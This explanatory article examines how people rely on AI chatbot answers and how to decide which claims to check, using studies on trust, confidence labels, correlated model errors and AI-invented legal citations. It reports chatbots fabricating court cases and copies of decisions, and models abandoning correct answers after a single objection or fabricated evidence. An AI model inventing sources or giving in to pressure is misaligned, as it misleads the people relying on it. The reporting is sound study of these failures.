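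Readers benefit from citations only if they open them. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some answers also lack citations. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 6.4% of the overviews for low-risk health questions had none, compared with 17.6% for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies.

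## Do people trust AI answers more than they should?

Many people accept wrong answers from AI too often, but they also reject right ones. In most experiments, the bigger problem is that they are poor at telling the two apart.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting or checking them when they are wrong. People can fail by accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure these failures, adds that a user who follows every suggestion from an accurate system is complying rather than relying on it appropriately, even if the results are good.

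### Why average trust can mislead

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets seven right. A reader accepts seven of the answers, so her trust seems to match the chatbot's accuracy.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Answer is wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

But she accepted two wrong answers and rejected two right ones, so she relied appropriately in only six of the ten cases. If she had accepted every answer, she would have done so in seven. She accepted 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, which means she could hardly tell them apart.

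The same thing happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI system that combined several types of input and was right 75% of the time. They relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of cases when it gave a single overall recommendation. Separate advice for each type of input raised this to 63.1%, explanations raised it to 63.9%, and both together raised it to 66.9%.

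The participants seem to have become better judges of the advice, but the paper found that they had only followed it more often. If people accept ten percentage points more of the right advice and also ten points more of the wrong advice, appropriate reliance rises by

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points

which is about the whole improvement. Following all the advice would have given 75%, more than any of the four groups achieved. As models become more accurate, a user who never questions them will be right more often, but will be no better protected against the errors that remain.

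### What readers can tell from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw the model's explanations but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

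In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations as the models normally write them. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also much worse than the models at telling which answers were right. The table gives the AUROC for both participants and models, where 50% is chance and 100% would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

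| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. The other 179 participants had less confidence in answers that began with words like "I am not sure" and more confidence in answers with longer explanations. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

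Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgments where the two already matched. In those judgments, readers' estimates were more accurate and readers were better at spotting wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

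Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions, and rejecting it did not improve their accuracy. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Today's models are also far more accurate. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on how people read rather than on how much a model knows.

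### When a chatbot sounds unsure

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between doubt and certainty is very large. Reacting this strongly to doubt helps people only if the answers that sound doubtful are usually wrong.

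An experiment from September 2023 tested how expressed doubt affects people who are free to check an AI's answers. Researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they wanted. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with an expression of doubt.

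| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI, half with "It's unclear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

People without AI did better than people whose AI never expressed doubt, probably because nearly everyone without AI looked for the answer themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites this result as evidence that access to AI can make people check less and perform worse.

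Most of the difference came from doubt expressed in the first person ("I'm not sure"). The impersonal version seemed to help less, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the researchers assigned the doubt at random, it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer expressed doubt (75.7%) as when it didn't (73.6%). Seeing a chatbot sometimes admit doubt therefore seems to have made people more careful in general.

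Caution was unusually worthwhile in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, equally cautious users would spend more effort for each error they caught.

### Confidence labels, sources and disclaimers

A much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested several ways of showing how reliable an answer is. In June 2025, 5,151 American users of AI each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about a physics calculation, the dose of labetalol (a drug for high blood pressure) or caring for a snake plant. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources or a combination of these.

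On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the signal was meaningless, yet it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. None of the designs made a large difference. But participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment only shows how people react to seeing them.

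Opening an answer's sources seems to help. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which sources made AI answers seem more credible. Participants who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, but they still accepted some wrong ones.

A confidence percentage can also mislead users who misunderstand it. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Even users who take the percentage as the probability that the answer is correct can trust it too much, since Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on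 average.

General disclaimers have a different weakness. In the labetalol example, the right answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which is sensible but couldn't help anyone tell which dose was wrong. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same problem, because it applies equally to every sentence above it. Participants did rate the medical answers less accurate than the others, but this was general caution about the subject.

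One interviewee suggested that chatbots should highlight or bold the parts that need checking. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which colour-coding parts of an answer by factual accuracy made the answer easier to check. In another, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Unlike a disclaimer, highlighting can direct a reader to a particular sentence, but it is useful only if the system highlights the right one.

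### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Respondents rated the answers an average of 3.14 out of 5 for trustworthiness, slightly lower than for accuracy (3.39) and believability (3.41). Four in five had noticed false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days.

Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked the answers, and 39 said they never did. The rest checked some of the time, most often by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing answers from several chatbots. Thirty-nine percent gave the importance of the subject as a reason for checking.

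Over 95% of the users asked were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. They may be overconfident, since similar users in the experiment rated right answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

People may also overstate how much they check. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, participants opened at least one of the AI's links for about a third of the questions. But for about two thirds, they said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

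The survey excluded 1,586 people because they used AI less than once a month, so it can't show how many people avoid chatbots out of distrust. Avoiding a chatbot out of distrust when it would have been right is also a form of under-reliance.

### Blaming one chatbot or all of them

Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated the chatbot, then learned whether its answer was right. Among those who had seen some sign of its confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. People who had seen a high-confidence answer lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.57 points compared with 0.41). The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether a run of correct answers would restore trust.

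It also doesn't show whether people lost trust in other chatbots. One interviewee's reaction suggests that some would. Asked to imagine a single chatbot giving a wrong answer with high confidence, he replied, "I would probably not use AI again."

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on people's views of AI in government. Participants generalised the failures of algorithms more broadly than those of humans. For example, after a program wrongly refuses someone a benefit, people are more likely to expect mistakes from other programs than they are to expect mistakes from other officials after an official makes the same error. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group whose members are much alike, rather than to a general dislike of algorithms.

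That assumption can be unfair to unrelated government systems, but it is more reasonable for chatbots because they share a training method. How much one chatbot's error should lower trust in another depends on how alike the two are.

Suppose a user thinks there are two types of chatbot. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, careful chatbots invent a date 5% of the time and bold ones 40% of the time. She thinks both types are equally common, so she expects an error rate of 22.5% from any chatbot she hasn't tried. Then chatbot A invents a birthday. Bold chatbots do this eight times as often, so the probability that A is bold rises from 50% to 89%, and her estimate of A's error rate rises to 36%. Her estimate for chatbot B should also rise to 36% if she is certain that B is the same type as A, but it should stay at 22.5% if B's type is unrelated to A's.

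Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. Pretraining gives them similar weaknesses, so a user who has been given an invented birthday has good reason to be wary of any chatbot that answers such a question from memory. But the AA-Omniscience results show that models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, so she would be wrong to assume that every chatbot guesses as often as the one that misled her.

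People can also misjudge AI by generalising from one kind of task to another. The Marginal Revolution blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people drew overly broad conclusions when AI failed at tasks that humans find easy or succeeded at those that humans find hard. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may seem untrustworthy for any task, although the cause may be the way it receives text. Conversely, a model that solves a difficult mathematics problem can still invent a stranger's birthday.

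People trust AI answers too much when they treat two chatbots as independent sources. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with AI help. When a team's own answer was right, the AI misled it 1.7% of the time, but this rose to over 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Because chatbots learn from much of the same text, they can make the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked the matter up separately.

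### Invented cases in court

Some of the best-documented examples of misplaced trust come from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

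*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most involve fake citations, but the database doesn't try to list every fake citation that people have filed.

A count of AI hallucinations in legal filings stood at 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had more than doubled to 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and on 23 November Robert (2026) put it at 2,334 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A separate British list had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

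The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts overall. But the recent figures may still rise. Charlotin seems to have added many older decisions during the year, because the four quarterly figures and the 712 from 2025 add up to about 230 fewer than the November total.

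Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't provide an error rate. But AI use in law is growing: *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while the number of cases fell, the risk per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the quarterly case counts.

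Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026 and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Most records of the lawyers' cases don't identify the AI tool. Of the 117 that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products made for lawyers. This is what one would expect if all language models share the fault, but it doesn't show which tool is most reliable, because more popular tools will appear more often.

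Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing invented cases despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers who had been warned that AI invents cases still had to check whether a particular case existed.

The database can record only over-reliance. If a lawyer ignores a real and useful precedent because it came from a chatbot, there is no invented citation for a judge to find.

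## How should a user decide which claims to rely on?

Users usually have to decide whether to act on a single claim or look it up first, and knowing which chatbot made the claim isn't enough to decide. Claude Fable 5.2 led the AA-Omniscience results in December 2026, yet about 13% of its answers to the benchmark's hard questions were wrong. On an easy question, such as the capital of France, even a much weaker model would almost certainly be right.

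A simple rule is to check a claim when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, H is the harm it would do if the user relied on it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that she can cancel a hotel booking for free until Friday. If the chance of error is 13% and a mistake would cost her 200 euros, relying on the claim costs her 0.13 × 200 = 26 euros on average. Phoning the hotel takes a few minutes, which she values at 5 euros, so she should phone. If the chance of error were 1% and the possible loss 20 euros, the average loss would be only 0.20 euros, so the call would not be worth her time.

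She only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point, which is c divided by H. That point is 2.5% when 200 euros are at stake and 25% when 20 euros are.

The rule assumes that the check catches every error in time to prevent the loss. If it catches only a share d of errors, the rule becomes p × H × d > c. The phone call would still be worth making if it caught at least about one error in five, but some of the risk would remain.

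Zong and colleagues open their paper with a case where the stakes are higher. Someone injured in an accident asks how long they have to file for damages and is told they have a year. If the real limit is shorter and they wait, they may lose the whole claim. If the claim is worth 20,000 euros and a check costs 50, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.25%, and few answers about local law are that safe. Harm to someone's health is harder to price, but the exact figure matters less because a very large H makes almost any doubt worth a check.

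### Estimating the chance of error

Published error rates average over many kinds of question, so they are only a rough guide to p. The kind of claim is a better guide. Facts that the training text repeats often, or that follow from a rule, are safer to rely on than arbitrary details that appear once or never. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, where all the models they tested hallucinated least in Python, one of the most widely used programming languages.

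Claims that require judgement are riskier than textbook facts. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study of up to 33 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71–77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about the same as random guessing. The researchers took the correct answers to these policy questions from En-ROADS, a climate simulator.

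Accuracy also varied with the language of the question, averaging 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was therefore nearly twice the rate in English. Heath (2026) notes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that only five models took this part of the test.

A model can also give a wrong answer because it is the obvious guess. In an example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the paper's measure, the phrase "computer scientist" was about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong society as with the right one. A detail is therefore not more trustworthy because it fits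 the type of person.

### One paragraph, claim by claim

A single paragraph often mixes safe and risky claims in the same confident tone. Suppose someone is planning a trip for 25 people and receives this answer about an invented museum:

> Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, and an earthquake destroyed much of the city in 1755. The Ferreira Tile Museum opened in 1931. It is closed on Mondays. Group tickets cost 8 euros each, so 25 people will pay 200 euros, and groups can cancel free of charge up to 48 hours before the visit.

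The table splits the answer into separate claims and ranks them by average loss. The chances of error are rough guesses based on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation up to 48 hours before | Arbitrary detail that may change | 13% | €200 | €26 |
| Closed on Mondays | Detail that may change, but a common pattern | 10% | €150 for a wasted coach trip | €15 |
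| Tickets cost €8 | Arbitrary detail that may change | 20% | €50 | €10 |
| 25 × 8 = 200 | Arithmetic | 0.1% | €50 | €0.05 |
| Opened in 1931 | Arbitrary detail | 20% | Nothing | €0 |
| Lisbon is the capital; earthquake in 1755 | Often repeated | Under 0.1% | Nothing | €0 |

The opening year is as likely to be wrong as the ticket price, but a wrong year would cost nobody on the trip anything. It would matter if the organiser printed the year in a brochure, and then the simplest solution might be to leave it out. The museum's own website should settle all of the top three claims, so one 5-euro check could prevent an average loss of 51 euros.

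It helps to separate a calculation from the facts that go into it. The multiplication behind the total of 200 euros is almost certainly right, but the total is wrong if the ticket price is wrong.

Splitting an answer into claims also shows that the whole answer is less likely to be correct than any one claim in it. If a paragraph contains ten claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The paragraph therefore has nearly a one in five chance of containing at least one false claim.

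Hu and colleagues found that models comparing two scientists sometimes chose the wrong one, even when they got the decisive fact about each scientist right in separate questions. Users who have confirmed both facts should therefore make the comparison themselves.

### Asking "are you sure?"

Questioning an answer is easy, but models often change their answers to agree with the user. In the UNESCO and UCL study, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, starting with simple disagreement and moving on to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence, and every model abandoned some of them. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that about four in five of the reversals came after a single objection.

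The last figure means that about 80% of the changes from right to wrong came at the first objection, not that one objection overturns 80% of right answers. If accuracy fell by 33 points, about 33 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong, about 26 of them at the first objection. That is still far too many for a user hoping to learn something from the model's reaction.

The researchers challenged only right answers, so this part of the study can't show how often a challenge corrects a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured the effect on both right and wrong answers. Models from the Qwen family answered four-option questions, received a challenge that contained no new information, replied, and then gave a final answer. When the reply was limited to 96 tokens, the challenge lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 points. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points.

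Whether a challenge helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let A be its initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

(1 − A) × r − A × k

which is positive only if A is below r/(r + k). Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its right ones. The limit is then 86%. If the model starts at 80%, a challenge adds 2 points, but if it starts at 95%, a challenge costs more than 3. Doubting everything a good model writes can make its answers worse.

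Asking again is less likely to help with short factual answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, and that neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Qwen results, because more reasoning can help a model choose among four options but can't supply a birthday it never learned. The same paper found that when a user disagrees and suggests another answer, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the suggestion. It is therefore safer to ask "Where did Adam Kalai get his doctorate?" than "Wasn't it Harvard?"

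If a model keeps its answer when challenged, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. With the rates above and an initial accuracy of 80%, 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones in every 100 would survive a challenge. A surviving answer would therefore have an 84% chance of being right, compared with 80% before the challenge.

Repeating a question may not reveal an error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people who put hard science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Anyone who repeats a question should start a new conversation, because a model can carry its earlier mistakes forward. Fan and colleagues found that wrong references from a first reply appeared again in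 later ones.

### Giving instructions in advance

Telling a model when to abstain works better than challenging it afterwards, although the wording matters. Zong and colleagues compared their longer prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about little-known subjects. The last two columns also count the answers it gave when made to guess:

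| Instruction | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The plain instruction produced the lowest error rate, but with it the model withheld more than half of the right answers. That instruction could suit someone for whom an error would do serious harm, while the longer prompt could suit someone who wants more answers and will check them. Other models responded differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions under the plain instruction, and its error rate among answers fell from 44% to 33%. Users can find out how a particular chatbot responds by trying the instruction on a few questions whose answers they already know.

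Of the three parts of the longer prompt, the stated score for abstaining had the most effect. A user could write, for example, that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues, leading models still answered too often for thresholds of 75% and 90%. Such an instruction makes errors less likely but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, so the traveller with 200 euros at stake, who needs to be 97.5% sure, can't get that assurance by telling a model to answer only when it is 97.5% sure.

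Telling a model not to give in to the user has improved accuracy in some models but not others. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on questions in which the user stated a false belief. The instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points, but did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's.

### Opening a source

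The strongest check is to read a source the model didn't write. If the chatbot supplies a link, opening it is usually the easiest way to start, but the reader has to find the claim on the page, since cited pages often don't support the claims they're cited for. The page also has to be current and published by someone in a position to know. For example, a museum's website is a better authority on its cancellation terms than a travel blog, even if the chatbot cited the blog.

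Finding a second source without the chatbot's help takes longer, but it also protects the user if the chatbot chose a bad page. The second source has to be independent of the first, because two articles that copied the same press release count as one. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* lacked even a second source, because they relied on ChatGPT to confirm that cases it had invented were real.

Finding nothing is sometimes informative too. If a complete court register has no entry for a case, the case almost certainly doesn't exist. But a web search that doesn't find a village councillor's birthday proves very little, because the date may not be online. Either way, the user has no grounds to rely on the chatbot's version.

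### Asking another company's model

A user can check a chatbot's answer by asking a second chatbot the same question. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the two often get the same questions wrong, and often give the same wrong answer when they do.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If their wrong answers then match one time in ten, they agree on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time. Now suppose instead that the second model errs half the time when the first does, and that their wrong answers then match 60% of the time. These are the results for 100 questions:

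| | Independent errors, 10% match | Linked errors, 60% match |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.4 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3.6 | 4 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 20 |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 0.4 / 64.4 = 0.6% | 6 / 76 = 7.9% |

The models in the last column agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true, and the difference is large enough to change what a user should do. If relying on a wrong claim would cost 200 euros, a remaining doubt of 0.6% means an expected loss of about 1.20 euros, so a 5-euro check is no longer worthwhile. With a doubt of 7.9%, the expected loss is about 16 euros, and the user should still open a source.

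The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models compared on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance.

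Choosing another company's model helped less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the wrong answers of two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm, after allowing for each model's accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The two models had no publicly stated relationship, so a user could reasonably have treated their answers as separate opinions.

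Later studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

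Adding more models doesn't remove an error they share. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

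For 30 models, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65. A user who consulted all 30 would learn less than from two independent estimates.

#### Why a different family helps only a little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain the small benefit of changing company. They gave pairs of models true and false claims to judge. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

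p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and it depends only on how often each model errs. In the linked example above, both error rates are 20% and the overlap is 10%, which implies a correlation of 0.375, since 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10.

When the researchers read the verdicts of 15 open models from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, with the match rate kept at 60%, that difference lowers the remaining doubt only from 7.7% to 6.7%. The measured benefit was about as small, with both models accepting 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Using a more accurate second model would usually help more than using one from a different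 family.

In the worst results, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false. This is a reason not to ask a second chatbot whether the first one's answer is true. If the user asks it the original question afresh instead, it may give a different answer.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no outside source. Each claim has an opposite, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. For example, 61 can't be both below and above 72. Depending on the data, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in writing. It missed the rest because the models consistently accepted the false version and rejected the true one. A user can try this by asking about the opposite claim in a new conversation, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the claim is true.

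#### When a second model is still worth asking

Most of these results come from multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where there are few ways to be wrong. An open question about a stranger's birthday has 364 wrong answers. Two models guessing at random will rarely pick the same date, so agreement would be strong evidence that both have learned it. In the linked example, if the rate at which the models match when both are wrong falls from 60% to 10%, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong falls from 7.9% to 1.4%.

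For example, the three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation each gave a different one, so comparing any two would have exposed the problem. But models sometimes make the same error on an open question. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that don't exist. When the invented thing was a module, a named section of code, more than one model had invented it in 55% of cases, compared with 25% of other cases. Module names probably follow patterns that lead different models to the same plausible invention, just as popular misconceptions lead them to the same wrong answer.

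A second model is better at exposing arbitrary inventions than mistakes that models are generally prone to make. Asking a second model is also a better check than asking the first one again. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Asking one model up to 32 times brought little improvement after about the eighth answer.

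Web search can remove even this advantage if both chatbots read the same pages. One experiment in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) gave models from three companies only documents that contained false information. The models agreed almost completely (0.96 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) and were wrong 99% of the time. A user who gets the same answer from two chatbots should check whether they cite the same article.

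Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. In the linked example, they give different answers to 24 questions in 100, and the first model is right on only 10 of those. When the models disagree, its chance of being right falls from 80% to 42%, which is a clear reason to open a source. Checking a source for every disagreement would catch 14 of the first model's 20 errors. It would miss the other six, where both models give the same wrong answer.

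### What products could display

Chatbots that search the web could do some of this work for the user by showing, beside each claim, the passage that supports it and the page's date. Checking a claim would then take seconds, which would lower c in the rule and make more checks worthwhile. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Checking sources seems to help people judge an answer, but many never open a link. A trial would have to test whether they would read a passage already on the screen.

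A product could also highlight doubtful claims, but they are hard to identify. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was up to 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A detector like that would often highlight the wrong claims when users asked about something unlike its training data.

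Another option is to ask several models the same question and tell the user when they disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* compared programs that different models had written for the same task. When all the programs behaved alike, they passed 95.2% of later tests, compared with 52.9% when the models were split, so disagreement is a useful warning sign for code. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose the models for factual questions. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write, using responses to unrelated prompts, and selected the groups of five whose writing was most diverse. These groups, which could not have been identified from company names alone, gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under a majority vote than groups of similar ability.

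A product could let users set how sure the model should be before it answers, with a low setting for a quiz and a high one for a legal deadline. The experiments with stated payoffs suggest that models would respond to such a control, but that a setting labelled "90% sure" would overstate the model's reliability unless the developer had tested it on the kinds of questions users ask.
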